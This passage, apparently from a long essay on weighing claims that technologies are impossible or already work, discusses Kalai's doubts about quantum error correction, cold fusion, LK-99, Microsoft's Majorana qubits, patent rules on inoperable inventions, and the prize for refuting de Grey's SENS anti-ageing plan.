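The article also describes a dispute that had already been settled. Some years earlier, Congress had paid for an attempt to make rain in Texas by setting off explosives in the sky, and enthusiasts had ridiculed the scientists who called it absurd. Few people remember that those scientists were right. Four predictions from one man don't give a success rate. To get one, somebody would have to record many forecasts in advance, both those that said "soon" and those that said "never", and then score them all. The 2021 contest on AI and competition mathematics did this, but only for forecasts a few years ahead.

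Proponents also make bad forecasts, and some are too pessimistic. In a 1908 speech quoted in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, Wilbur Wright confessed that in 1901, while he was building gliders, he had told his brother that men would not fly for 50 years. His forecast was as wrong as Newcomb's, but he did not conclude from his discouragement that the laws of nature ruled out flight.

Newcomb expected people to cite philosophers who had wrongly called things impossible. He correctly answered that past wonders don't show that everything is possible. An inventor can cite Newcomb's own mistake about flight in her defence only if she can find a similar mistake in the argument against her. The inventor of a perpetual-motion wheel, for example, would have to say which assumption behind the conservation of energy doesn't hold for her wheel.

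### How quantum computers correct errors

In the dispute about quantum computers, it is the proponents who have a theorem, and the sceptics who question its assumptions.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. Unlike an ordinary bit, a qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and qubits can be entangled, meaning you can't fully describe one without the others. A large quantum computer could simulate molecules and, using a method Peter Shor published in 1994, factor the huge numbers that protect much of the internet's traffic. But qubits are delicate. Even on good machines, about one in 1,000 two-qubit operations goes wrong, and breaking a code could take billions of operations.

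An ordinary computer can protect a bit by copying it and taking a majority vote. Naru News' *What is a logical qubit?* explains that this doesn't work for qubits because nobody can copy a qubit whose contents are unknown, and measuring it destroys the combination of 0 and 1. Engineers instead spread the information in one "logical" qubit over many physical ones. They use extra qubits to check repeatedly whether neighbouring qubits are still in the right relation to each other, without revealing what they contain. Mismatches show where an error has probably happened.

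The strength of such a code is measured by its distance, d, the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored information undetected. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors, so it fails only when at least four occur together in a pattern it cannot correct. In general, a failure takes at least (d + 1)/2 errors. If errors are independent and each has a chance p, the chance of four particular errors occurring together is p⁴.

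A larger code also has more qubits that can go wrong. Whether it is better overall depends on how p compares with a threshold, p_th. For the logical qubit's chance of failing, p_L, a common approximation is:

p_L ≈ A × (p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

If p is below the threshold p_th, every increase of 2 in the distance d divides the failure rate p_L by about p_th / p, a factor that physicists call Λ. Experimenters often estimate Λ from their results, as in *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026), which fits the formula p_L = AΛ^(−d/2), where A is a constant. A larger code fails less often if Λ is above 1 and more often if Λ is below 1.

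*Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) found a threshold of 0.7–0.8% in simulations of the surface code, a much-studied design that arranges qubits in a square grid. At a physical error rate of 0.5%, raising the distance from 3 to 17 cut the failure rate about 15-fold. The formula gives nearly the same answer, since each of the seven steps in distance divides the failure rate by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and 1.5⁷ ≈ 17. At physical error rates of 3% or more, the logical qubit's failure rate approached 50% at every size.

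The threshold theorem generalises this. According to the summary in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (Kalai, 2026), reliable quantum computation is possible if the noise is below some positive level and meets suitable conditions, roughly that errors are local and only weakly correlated. The theorem doesn't show that real machines meet those conditions.

### Kalai's argument from correlated errors

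Gil Kalai, an Israeli mathematician, holds that computationally superior quantum computers are "inherently impossible".

Kalai's best-known argument is a conjecture from 2006. Qubits 1 and 3 can be entangled indirectly by linking each of them to qubit 2. In a simple version of the standard model, each of the two operations has a small chance t of completely scrambling the pair it acts on. The procedure then scrambles 1 and 3 jointly only if both operations fail, which has a chance of t². If t is 0.005, t² is 0.000025. Kalai conjectures that this reduction doesn't occur in nature, and that any two entangled qubits are jointly scrambled at a rate close to t, which here would be about 200 times higher.

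If he is right, errors would arrive in bursts. He analyses a simple model in which every pair of qubits has a chance t of suffering an error, and a third of those errors hit both qubits. In a large machine, the chance that at least a fraction s of all the qubits go wrong together, for s below one half, is then at least about:

t × (1 − 2s) / (3(1 − s))

With t = 0.005 and s = 1/4, this is 0.0011, so a quarter of the qubits would fail together about once in 900 rounds. Adding more qubits wouldn't help, because error correction relies on four simultaneous errors being far rarer than one, and in this model they aren't.

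A law like this would block every design that stores information in entangled physical qubits, but so far it is only a conjecture. Kalai found it by asking what kind of noise would make error correction fail, and he doesn't identify a physical process that would produce such noise. He writes that he never saw the conjecture as a reason for people to change their minds about quantum computers. So it can justify asking for better measurements of the noise, but not claiming that quantum computers are impossible.

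Unlike Newcomb, Kalai has stated his assumption precisely enough for others to test it. The test would need only three or four qubits. Experimenters could entangle two qubits directly and then through a third, try each method on sixteen known inputs, and compare how often the pair gets scrambled jointly. Kalai accepts that few laboratories will bother, because they think he is so unlikely to be right, and that he may have to run the test himself on IBM's cloud service.

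Kalai's other argument, developed with Guy Kindler, assumes only ordinary noise. They argue that machines without error correction can't outperform classical computers, and that good error correction needs even less noise. In an April 2026 interview with Yuval Boger, who works for the quantum computing company QuEra, Kalai said that efforts to reduce noise would therefore "hit a wall".

### Aaronson's demand

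In 2004 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson challenged sceptics of quantum computing to produce a "Sure/Shor separator", a property that separates the quantum states people have surely made already from the states that Shor's algorithm would need. If small experiments work and a large quantum computer can't, something has to go wrong in between, and Aaronson wanted sceptics to say what goes wrong and where.

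It is fair to ask sceptics to predict where a technology will fail, and they can do so. A commenter on Scott Aaronson's blog described Rational Quantum Mechanics, a theory in which gravity limits how much information a set of qubits can hold. It predicts that the advantage of quantum algorithms such as Shor's will stop growing by the time a machine has 1,000 perfect qubits. Aaronson said he was glad to see a clear prediction and hoped the theory's supporters wouldn't change their criteria if it failed.

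In July 2026, Aaronson argued with the philosopher Amit Hagar in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* about who has the burden of proof. Aaronson asked sceptics for more than a separator. If quantum computers can never beat classical ones, he said, then a classical computer must be able to simulate any realistic quantum system efficiently, and sceptics should explain how. The computer scientist Boaz Barak calls such a world "Skepticland". Quantum mechanics would still offer an exponential advantage there in theory, but nobody could ever build a machine that had it.

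Hagar replied that he ruled nothing out and doubted only the assumption about noise. Quantum mechanics doesn't imply that errors are nearly independent, he said, so somebody has to measure whether they are. He cited Oda and colleagues (2026), who predicted the behaviour of superconducting qubits seven times better when they allowed for noise correlated over time. That doesn't show that error correction will fail, since the threshold theorem holds even with some correlation. But Hagar only doubted the assumption, and he had explained why and proposed a test, which was to run a machine for a long time and see how quickly the correlations die away.

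Kalai suggested splitting the burden. Proponents should show that overcoming the engineering obstacles to good error correction is not far beyond reach, and sceptics should show that these obstacles are physical limits, not just engineering problems. Hagar accepted this proposal, which is close to the rule that each side argues for what it asserts.

Aaronson's larger demand is still reasonable, because Kalai does claim that quantum computers will never have an advantage. Kalai concedes that the demand for classical simulations is "a fair point", but answers that you can have good reason to think an efficient method exists before anyone has found it. That may be so, but he still has to establish a law about noise and give a reason to think that classical computers can efficiently simulate every realistic quantum system.

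### What the experiments show

In 2024 Google stored one logical qubit in a surface code of distance 7, using 101 physical qubits. *Quantum Technologies* (2026) reports that the logical qubit failed in 0.143% of rounds and that each increase of 2 in distance divided the failure rate by 2.14. At that rate of improvement, reaching one failure in a trillion rounds would take 28 more steps. The code would then have a distance of 63 and need nearly 8,000 physical qubits for each logical one. If better parts raised the factor to 10, the same target would take ten steps and about 1,500 physical qubits.

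Other teams have found the same pattern. *Teleportation of Logical Qubits using Lattice Surgery with Superconducting Circuits* (2026) cites a second below-threshold experiment, published in 2025. *Quantum Technologies* reports that, with qubits made from single atoms, increasing the code distance from 3 to 5 roughly halved the failure rate, to 0.62% per round. In October 2026, *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* reported that larger codes did better on an IBM processor that outsiders can use through the cloud, although the researchers had selected which patches of the chip to use.

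The lowest failure rate comes from Quantinuum, a company that uses electrically charged atoms as qubits. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports the rate as 0.0005%, or one in 200,000. According to Naru News, the experiment used 73 qubits and stored information without computing anything.

Computing with logical qubits is less advanced. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* reports three basic operations at distance 3. In simulations, larger codes clearly improved all three once the researchers halved the physical error rates. Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran an optimisation method on 12 logical qubits, using 2,132 two-qubit operations. However, they did not show that the whole computation was fault-tolerant, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). Quantum Frontiers' *What is next in quantum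 advantage?* sets the next goal at 100 good logical qubits running perhaps 100,000 operations. Even that would fall short of the first applications by at least a factor of ten.

Larger codes have been shown to reduce errors, at least for storing information, so a sceptic can no longer cite the lack of such a demonstration. A sceptic can still point out that nobody has shown that a large computation will work.

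The Quantinuum result also seems hard to reconcile with Kalai's bursts. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, Aaronson says that the error rate for two-qubit operations is now below 0.1% on several kinds of machine. If t were 0.001, a quarter of the qubits in Kalai's simple model would fail together about once in 4,500 rounds. Quantinuum's logical qubit failed about 44 times less often than that. The comparison is rough, because Kalai's t covers just one kind of error and could be well below the total, and he doesn't offer the model as a full description of the noise. But he would now have to say how small t can be before the conjecture no longer threatens error correction.

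There could still be rarer surprises, and Craig Gidney, who works on quantum error correction, warned in a comment on the same post that existing experiments probably wouldn't have caught them. Google once found that rare events, perhaps cosmic rays, were causing about one failure in a million in a simpler code, and later reduced this to about one in ten billion. Even the original problem would have been very hard to notice in a logical qubit that already fails once in 1,000 rounds. Gidney will declare victory over Kalai when someone achieves about one error in a trillion basic logical operations, and he puts the chance of this happening before 2030 at more than 90%.

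Another commenter pointed out that Google's simulations had predicted the improvement factor only to within 14%, while the uncertainty in the measurement was about 1%. Some of the noise therefore remains unexplained, but that doesn't mean Kalai's conjecture explains it.

### What Kalai says now

Kalai told Boger that the error-correction results were "not strong enough so far" to refute him, though he thought he should study them carefully. In his September 2026 paper, shortly before the Quantinuum announcement, he described the conjecture as still open.

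Aaronson thinks experiments have already refuted Kalai's claim that errors in quantum computers are correlated. In those experiments, the chance that all of a circuit's operations succeed is roughly the product of their separate chances, as it would be if errors were independent. Kalai correctly replies that this measures how often nothing goes wrong, not what happens when something does. If a circuit has 1,000 operations and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, all of them succeed in about 37% of runs. That figure would be the same whether the errors in the other runs each damaged one qubit or thirty.

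The argument he made with Kindler is in more trouble. Kalai agrees that it is wrong if a machine without error correction has really outperformed classical computers. He and his colleagues have studied Google's 2019 claim to have done this and consider it inconclusive, partly because Google never published the error rates of the individual operations. Ars Technica's *Sooner than expected?* (2026) gives some reason for caution, reporting that better classical methods had weakened another such claim. But Aaronson points to newer experiments with about 100 qubits, which he says clearly beat any existing classical computer, and Kalai says he has not studied every experiment. A single valid result would be enough to refute the argument. In an interview that Kalai quotes on his blog, Aaronson says that Kalai's path to being vindicated has been "getting narrower and narrower".

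Kalai doesn't ask governments to stop funding the technology. He told Boger that public policy should follow the scientific consensus, which is against him, and that he was glad humanity had spent billions of dollars to test his theory.

Kalai is less definite about what would change his mind, and says it would probably take a series of experiments. His paper does mention one thing he thinks nobody can make: a surface code of distance 15, which needs about 449 qubits, with noise good enough for fault tolerance. If Google's factor of 2.14 still applied at that size, the logical qubit would fail about once in 15,000 rounds. Kalai could say now what failure rate he expects instead, and an experiment on a machine far too small to break encryption could then show which prediction was right.

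## What changes when someone says the technology works

Google could answer doubts about error correction with measurements because it had built a logical qubit and run it. Someone who says that a technology works is saying that something happened, and other people need to be able to check that it did. She owes them:

- her data, including the runs that went badly;
- her method, in enough detail for a stranger to repeat it;
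- controls, which are runs that leave out the supposed cause;
- an estimate of how far off her measurements could be.

Suppose the engineer with the jaw-powered hearing aid says it ran for a week. A good control would be to put it in a dummy whose jaw doesn't move. If it runs for a week there too, something else is powering it.

Critics can also ask for other people to repeat the work, but they should say beforehand what result would satisfy them. One critic might want two outside laboratories to test sealed copies of the hearing aid on ten wearers each for a week. If both succeed, he should accept the claim or point to a specific fault rather than just ask for a third laboratory, because the engineer could never finish if he kept adding more.

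### Cold fusion

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. It normally takes temperatures of millions of degrees, because nuclei repel each other. In March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann said they had seen signs of fusion at room temperature in a small laboratory cell. They had run a current through a palladium electrode in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen that palladium absorbs. They reported more heat than they thought chemistry could explain.

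Fleischmann and Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had achieved cold fusion. Ball recalls in *Has the case for fusion gone cold* that they revealed very little about their method, so scientists who tried to repeat the experiment had to guess at much of it. Those scientists rarely saw extra heat, and never consistently.

Cold fusion experiments also failed to produce the expected radiation. When deuterium nuclei fuse in the usual way, about half of the reactions release a neutron, so one watt of heat should come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second. A group at Osaka University initially measured about one a second in 1989, according to *Critical Review of Theoretical Models for Anomalous Effects (Cold Fusion)*. The review also found that the claimed heat was about 100,000 times what the measured tritium, another product of fusion, could account for. Anyone who still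 believed in the heat therefore had to claim a new kind of nuclear reaction and support that claim too.

A panel for the US Department of Energy examined the evidence for cold fusion in 1989. *Gatekeeping* (2026), a history of the affair, reprints the panel's conclusion that the results did not "present convincing evidence that useful sources of energy will result". The panel advised against special funding but recommended that researchers concentrate on confirming or disproving the excess heat.

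*Gatekeeping* argues that the panel should instead have asked whether there was convincing evidence that cold fusion held nothing of interest. With so much at stake, wrongly dismissing it would have been a very serious mistake.

The stakes matter for funding. If cold fusion would be worth $1 trillion, a $10 million test pays off on average when the chance of success is above 1 in 100,000. But the stakes don't affect whether fusion took place in the cell, and the panel was right that nobody had shown that it did. The standard in *Gatekeeping* also seems too generous, because it would let anyone who promised enough claim public money until somebody proved them wrong.

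The department held a second review in 2004, and accounts of it differ widely. *Two-level systems coupled to an oscillator*, which offers a theory of how cold fusion might work, reports that most of the reviewers' comments on excess heat were favourable and that most reviewers recommended funding. Silicon Republic's *Google gives up on taboo cold fusion dream after spending $10m* says that the department's later reviews showed no evidence that cold fusion was possible. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a reviewer can find a heat measurement interesting and want it followed up without accepting that fusion caused it.

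Supporters of cold fusion admit that the results are hard to repeat. *Enhancement Mechanisms of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* counts more than 3,000 papers on cold fusion and related effects and cites poor reproducibility as one of the main reasons other scientists don't accept them.

In 2015 Google began funding a careful re-examination of cold fusion, on which it spent $10 million, the figure in Silicon Republic's headline. UBC Science's *Scientists revisit the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) describes a group of about 30 researchers from Google, three universities and a national laboratory. Their *Nature* paper, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), reported no evidence of the effect. This null result is more convincing than most because the team was sympathetic. It started from the possibility that scientists had dismissed cold fusion too early and, according to Physics World's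 *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019), still thought so afterwards.

In 2025 a University of British Columbia group that had taken part reported, also in *Nature*, that loading a palladium target with extra deuterium raised the rate of fusion by about 15%. But the group fired deuterium ions into the target at high energy, which physicists already knew could cause fusion, and the machine used far more energy than it produced. The result doesn't support what Pons and Fleischmann claimed.

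### LK-99

The dispute about LK-99 lasted months instead of decades, partly because the material was cheap to make. A superconductor carries current without resistance, but at ordinary pressure all the known ones work only when very cold. In July 2023 a South Korean team reported that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature. *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O* (2023) summarises their evidence. As the material cooled through about 378 K (105 °C), its resistance fell sharply, to zero by their account, and it repelled magnetic fields.

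The samples also contained copper sulphide, whose crystal structure changes at about 104 °C. As it cools through that temperature, its resistance falls by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. *First order transition* describes a mixture of LK-99 and copper sulphide whose resistance dropped sharply at the temperature the Korean team had reported but never reached zero.

This didn't immediately settle the matter. *On the Experimental Evidence for Possible Superconductivity in LK99* (2023) examined whether an impurity making up about 5% of a sample could explain the strong magnetic effects too. It also listed two partly positive results from other laboratories, one of superconductivity below 110 kelvin and one of a sample that floated above a magnet, with a transition at about 325 kelvin. These temperatures were far apart and neither matched the original 378 kelvin, so the results did little to confirm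 the Korean team's claim. The paper's own samples, which also contained copper sulphide, showed no superconductivity.

The most convincing replication made three comparisons. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) reports that:

1. samples made closely to the published recipe, with copper sulphide in them, showed the same odd electrical and magnetic behaviour;
2. a sample without copper sulphide showed none of it, and had a resistivity above 10¹¹ ohm-centimetres, which makes it an excellent insulator;
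3. copper sulphide on its own did show it.

This laboratory saw the same effect as the Korean team and found its cause. If it had simply failed to see the effect, people would have wondered what it did wrong.

### Microsoft's Majorana claims

Microsoft wants to build qubits that make fewer errors and so need less error correction. Theory predicts that electrons in a very thin superconducting wire can act together as "Majorana" quasiparticles, one at each end. A topological qubit would spread its information between these ends, so that noise at one end couldn't easily disturb it. But flaws in the wire can produce signals very similar to those of the quasiparticles.

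In 2018 a Microsoft-funded team at Delft University of Technology reported in *Nature* that a wire's electrical conductance had levelled off at exactly the value theory predicts for a Majorana. The team withdrew the paper in March 2021. According to its *Retraction Note*, when the researchers plotted their data over the full range, including parts they had not released before, some points lay outside the error bars. QuTech's *Retracted Majorana papers* reports that outside experts found no fabrication, but did find that the team had selected data that supported the effect and left out data that raised questions. One of the experts, Patrick Lee, said in Physics World's *Retraction of Nature paper puts Majorana research on a new path* that he thought the researchers had got caught up in the excitement.

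In February 2025 Microsoft announced a chip called Majorana 1 and said in a press release that it had made the first topological qubit. The accompanying *Nature* paper did not make that claim, as Physics World pointed out. The paper reported a signal that jumped between two levels, which Microsoft interpreted as the wire switching parity, between an odd and an even number of electrons. When Chetan Nayak, who leads the work, presented the evidence at a physics meeting that March, many physicists in the audience doubted it, according to Rini.

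One of the doubters was Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews. A wire can hold its parity only if it has an energy gap, which keeps stray particles out. Microsoft had chosen where to measure with its "topological gap protocol", software that looks for such a gap in measurements of the current through the wire. Legg, in *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport*, which *Nature* published in June 2026, went back to the data from those measurements. He found three main problems:

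- In one device, the software found a gap at one setting of the contacts and no gap in the same region at another.
- The code matched positive voltages with negative ones by their place in a list, although the list ran from −66.18 to +63.64 microvolts and so wasn't symmetrical.
- A reviewer had asked whether there were regions where things hadn't worked. Microsoft answered that it had studied the only region that passed within the range it explored. After correcting the code, Legg found others.

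He could do this only because Microsoft had put the data online, although not in the paper. That was to its credit.

Microsoft replied in the same issue that the bug was minor. Fixing it changed the calculated gap by less than 5 microelectronvolts at more than 96% of points. That is only partly reassuring, because the best gaps in devices of this type were about 30 microelectronvolts. Microsoft mainly argued that its conclusion didn't depend on the software, which had been "a practical tuning tool". The company said the signal itself showed that there was a gap, because a wire without one couldn't produce it. The signal had also disappeared when the researchers cut the measuring loop, and they had seen it in a second device.

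Microsoft had earlier claimed more for the software. *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)* (2025) called it "a statistical test". That is compatible with describing it as a tuning tool, but if it was used only for tuning, the signal alone has to support the whole claim. Legg objects that using the signal to establish the gap reverses the order of the original argument.

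Microsoft also complained that Legg offered no alternative model that would produce the signal. He didn't need one, because he was mostly expressing doubt, and he supported the specific errors he alleged. But Microsoft's controls are evidence too, and anyone who wants to dismiss the signal entirely should explain why it vanished when the loop was cut. Legg's paper suggests a test that could satisfy both sides. If Microsoft is right, the signal should also appear in the other regions that pass the protocol. Microsoft said that measuring all of them was outside the scope of its study, but it could still measure them after predicting where the signal should and shouldn't appear.

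Instead, the company announced a better chip, Majorana 2, three weeks before Legg's critique came out. *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device* (2026) reports that replacing aluminium with lead made the parity last about 20 seconds, compared with 1 to 12 thousandths of a second before. This would be useful in a qubit, but it doesn't show that the wire contains Majoranas. The paper acknowledges that the simple model behind one of its measurements also fits an ordinary electron state.

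Microsoft now aims to demonstrate practical quantum computing by 2029 (Howlett, 2026, *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip*). Legg said that the company couldn't present this date as credible without the physics to support it, and the physicist Sergey Frolov went further, saying that the 2025 paper probably needs retracting (Howlett, 2026, *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up*).

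In an interview with Reuters, Nayak compared the critics to people who argue about whether flight is possible while standing next to an aeroplane (IT之家, *《自然》刊文再质疑微软量子计算重大突破，双方各执一词*, 2026). The comparison would be fair if the critics could test the hardware themselves. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has seen private as well as public results and has moved Microsoft into the last phase of a programme that assesses quantum computers. Udinmwen reported in September, in *DARPA is about to get close to Microsoft's biggest quantum gamble yet* (2026), that Microsoft has since agreed to give the agency access to the hardware at a new centre in Maryland. DARPA's decision is some evidence that the work is promising, but other physicists can't check the private results behind it.

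### What a refuted claim leaves open

Showing that LK-99 isn't a superconductor is almost no evidence about other materials. Suppose you thought there was a 50% chance that some material superconducts at room temperature and ordinary pressure, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that LK-99 does if any material does. Learning that it doesn't should lower your 50% to about 49.97%. If the Korean announcement had raised your estimate, it should return to roughly what it was before.

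BINUS University's *Major(ana) Backpedaling* quotes the theorist Marcel Franz as saying, after the 2021 retraction, that from the standpoint of theory there was no doubt Majoranas should exist in wires like those in the retracted paper. Researchers are still designing devices around them, as in *Proposing one-sided tetrons as topological qubits for Majorana-based quantum computation* (2026). Neither the theory nor the design work supports Microsoft's claim to have made a topological qubit.

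The failures weakened the case for cold fusion more. The claim that fusion near room temperature could produce useful heat was narrower, and researchers have tried many versions over more than 30 years. It also conflicted with what physicists knew about nuclear reactions. So the null results count against the general idea and not just the Utah cell, although they don't prove it impossible.

A refuted claim can also put people off studying anything similar. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* says the failures effectively disqualified the subject from further study. Funders had good reason to stop paying for copies of the Utah cell, but less reason to avoid all experiments with deuterium and metals.

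### How many failed replications are enough?

It depends on how likely each attempt was to succeed if the claim is true. If q is the chance that one attempt would find a real effect, and the attempts are independent, n failures multiply the odds on the claim by:

(1 − q)ⁿ

This assumes that nobody would see the effect if it weren't real. For someone who starts out giving the claim a 50% chance, the results are:

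| Chance that one attempt would find a real effect | After 1 failure | After 5 failures | After 20 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 47% | 37% | 11% |

Five failed replications nearly rule out an effect that should usually appear, but they are only weak evidence against one that appears one time in ten. A claimant who defends her effect by saying it is that rare should have seen about nine failures of her own for each success, and she should publish them. She can't use this defence if she reported that the effect appeared nearly every time.

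She can still say that the replicators lacked the skill or the right sample. Sometimes this is true. In August 2023 *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023) found that nobody had reproduced the original claim and that the results varied widely, probably because samples were uneven and there was no precise recipe. When everyone works from the same poor recipe, their failures aren't independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the recipe leaves out something essential. Then, even if the effect is real, there is at least a 20% chance that everyone who follows the recipe will fail. Starting from even odds, no number of failures could bring the claim below:

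0.2 / (0.2 + 1) ≈ 17%

After several failed replications, changing the arrangement is more useful than repeating the same attempt. The claimant could send her own sample to a critic's laboratory, or run the experiment there herself. The 1989 panel on cold fusion encouraged such cooperative experiments to settle disputes about excess heat. A claimant who refuses, or who has kept her method secret, has little right to complain that others did the experiment wrong.

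If someone who says the technology works blames a failed replication on the replicator's lack of skill, she should describe that skill in a way that others can measure. Cold fusion's supporters have said, for example, that the heat appears only when the palladium holds nearly one deuterium atom for each palladium atom. This condition is fair because a replicator can check it. If a replicator meets it and still sees no heat, the supporters shouldn't add another condition without independent evidence for it.

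Replicators must also show that they would have noticed the effect. A team looking for one watt of extra heat can put a one-watt electric heater in the cell and see whether its instruments detect it. The third LK-99 study was even more convincing because its samples reproduced the original signals, which made it hard to argue that they were the wrong material.

### Patents for inventions that seem unable to work

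American patent examiners have to rule on such claims without waiting decades for replications. As with Gould's laser, they can't reject an application merely because nobody has built the invention. Under USPTO's *2164.07 Relationship of Enablement Requirement to Utility Requirement of 35 U.S.C. 101* (2013), an examiner who thinks an invention is inoperative or contradicts known scientific principles must give a reasonable basis for thinking so before the applicant has to provide evidence that would convince someone skilled in the field.

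Under USPTO guidance, a patent examiner must treat a claimed use as credible unless the reasoning behind it is seriously flawed or the facts don't fit the reasoning. Rejections on these grounds are rare. The USPTO's past examples include a perpetual motion machine, a way to change the taste of food with a magnetic field, a method of controlling ageing and a flying machine that worked by flapping. Birds fly by flapping, so rejecting that machine would have required an objection to its particular design.

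Mitchell Swartz tried to patent an invention based on cold fusion. In *In re Swartz* (2002), the Federal Circuit explained that an examiner has reason to doubt an invention that involves "implausible scientific principles". The examiner had cited published work, and the patent office's appeal board agreed that nobody could reproducibly obtain the result Swartz claimed. Swartz then had to supply evidence that would persuade a skilled reader, and the court held that he hadn't.

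Another applicant, Lin, argued that the evidence against Pons and Fleischmann didn't apply to him. According to Sunstein's *Patents on the Fringe*, he said that they had described a batch process, while his produced excess heat continuously. He had a point, since refuting one design doesn't refute another. But he also claimed that his own process produced excess heat, and its difference from theirs was no evidence of that. The board upheld the rejection of both his applications.

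*Chapter §10.06 Inoperability* records that the invention in *Newman v. Quigg* was an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". The patent office called it a perpetual motion machine. Unlike most inventors with an untested idea, Joseph Newman had built a device that could be measured. During the lawsuit, the National Bureau of Standards tested it and found that it always put out less energy than it took in. The Federal Circuit upheld the rejection of his patent application in 1989. The conservation of energy had given the examiner a reason for doubt, and Newman's own evidence couldn't overcome the bureau's measurements.

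## A full example: the 2005–2006 prize for refuting a plan to reverse ageing

The National Bureau of Standards could measure Newman's machine because he had built it. The British researcher Aubrey de Grey proposed a way to reverse human ageing, but most of the treatments in his plan didn't exist, so there was nothing comparable to measure. Many specialists thought the plan was nonsense, and in 2005 a magazine offered $20,000 to any of them who could show that it was.

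### Seven kinds of damage

De Grey called his plan Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. Senescence is the decline that comes with age, and a few animals seem to escape it. *Cellular Senescence*, a 2021 review, cites the rougheye rockfish, which can live for about two centuries without apparent decline. The rockfish shows that an animal with a backbone can age extremely slowly, but not that anyone could stop ageing in a mouse or a person.

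De Grey and several colleagues set out the reasoning behind SENS in *Time to talk SENS* (2002):

1. The chemical processes that keep us alive, known together as metabolism, also produce toxins.
2. The toxins damage the body, which repairs most of the damage but not all of it.
3. The remaining damage builds up and eventually makes people ill.

Doctors could try to intervene at any of these stages. But getting the body to make far fewer toxins would mean redesigning metabolism, and treating the diseases of old age eventually fails if the damage keeps growing. De Grey therefore wanted to repair the damage itself, which he sorted into seven kinds.

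| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Cells die and the body doesn't replace them. | Supply new ones from stem cells. |
| Senescent cells, which no longer divide, stay in the body and harm it. | Kill them. |
| Mutations in the cell nucleus cause cancer. | Delete the genes that let cancers keep growing. |
| Mutations build up in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and have a few genes of their own. | Put working copies of those genes in the nucleus. |
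| Waste builds up inside cells. | Add enzymes from microbes that can digest it. |
| Waste builds up between cells. | Get the immune system to clear it. |
| Chemical links form between proteins and stiffen tissues such as arteries. | Give drugs that break the links. |

Other scientists had discovered all seven. De Grey added the claim that the list was complete and that repairing everything on it would therefore be enough.

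His possibility claim was that these repairs could stop people dying of old age. He proposed that researchers develop all seven and try them together, first in mice. In an article for the BBC, he also forecast that every part should be "fully working in mice within just 10 years", and that getting them all to work in humans might take only another ten. Estep, Kaeberlein and colleagues quote this article in their 2006 entry for the prize, *Life Extension Pseudoscience and the SENS Plan*.

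In academic journals he made a more careful claim, which the BBC's readers presumably never saw. *Is SENS a farrago?* (2006) says only that the repairs "may be sufficiently feasible" to prevent death from old age within decades.

### Warner's objections and the flying pigs

In November 2005 the gerontologist Huber Warner and 27 colleagues attacked SENS in the journal *EMBO Reports*. They pointed out that none of its treatments, used alone, had lengthened the life of any organism. They also multiplied together each part's chance of success, which made the whole plan look far less likely to succeed than any single part.

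Multiplying suits a forecast that every part will work by a certain date, but it is a poor way to judge whether the parts are worth developing. If each repair had a 10% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would work is one in ten million. But the chance that at least one would work is:

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

A treatment that removed just one kind of damage might still prevent a lot of disease, so a funder could think SENS would almost certainly fail to reverse ageing and still want to pay for some of the research.

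De Grey (2005) replied in the same issue with *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology*. He opened with the remark about flying machines that Kelvin apparently never made. He then argued that medicine is a kind of engineering, and that engineers don't expect one part to do the job of the whole. He said nobody blamed Henry Ford for failing to warn customers that the separate parts of a car won't move if you pour burning petrol on them.

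This is a good answer to the point about lifespan. If seven kinds of damage can each kill you at about the same age, repairing one of them may not help you live much longer. But an engineer can test on a bench whether a carburettor mixes fuel and air, and a biologist can likewise check whether an enzyme clears waste from a mouse's cells without waiting to see how long the mouse lives. De Grey needed to provide that kind of evidence for each repair. He cited a clinical trial of a drug that breaks the links between proteins. Most of the other repairs had nothing so advanced to support them, whereas Ford's cars already ran by the time he was selling them.

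De Grey also said that SENS had never been presented as complete in every detail, and that the plans for the Apollo programme and the Human Genome Project were also incomplete when those projects started. A rough plan can be enough to start a project, but it is a weak basis for predicting when every part will work.

One of Warner's co-signatories, Richard Miller of the University of Michigan, then wrote a satirical open letter about pigs' inability to fly. He listed seven differences between pigs and birds, and some strategies for dealing with the problem. His point was presumably that anyone can divide an impossible task into seven parts and name a remedy for each.

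De Grey (2005), in *Debating Immortality*, answered in the same spirit. He wrote that humans had gone from flightless to flying in only a few years by building machines, without changing their own anatomy, and that pigs could use the same machines. The serious idea here is that an engineer may reach a goal by a route that biologists haven't considered. But aeroplanes already existed when de Grey made this argument, and no comparable technology existed for rejuvenating old mice.

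Miller's joke didn't prove much either. The fact that one seven-part plan is silly doesn't show that another is. To support the objection, a critic would have to say which of the proposed repairs was as unrealistic as giving a pig wings.

### The terms of the prize

The magazine was MIT's *Technology Review*. In early 2005 it had published a sceptical profile of de Grey, along with a column in which the editor, Jason Pontin, called him "a troll" and criticised his beard and his beer drinking. According to Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy*, Pontin later acknowledged that neither article had tried to disprove de Grey's ideas. By June he still hadn't found a working gerontologist to do it.

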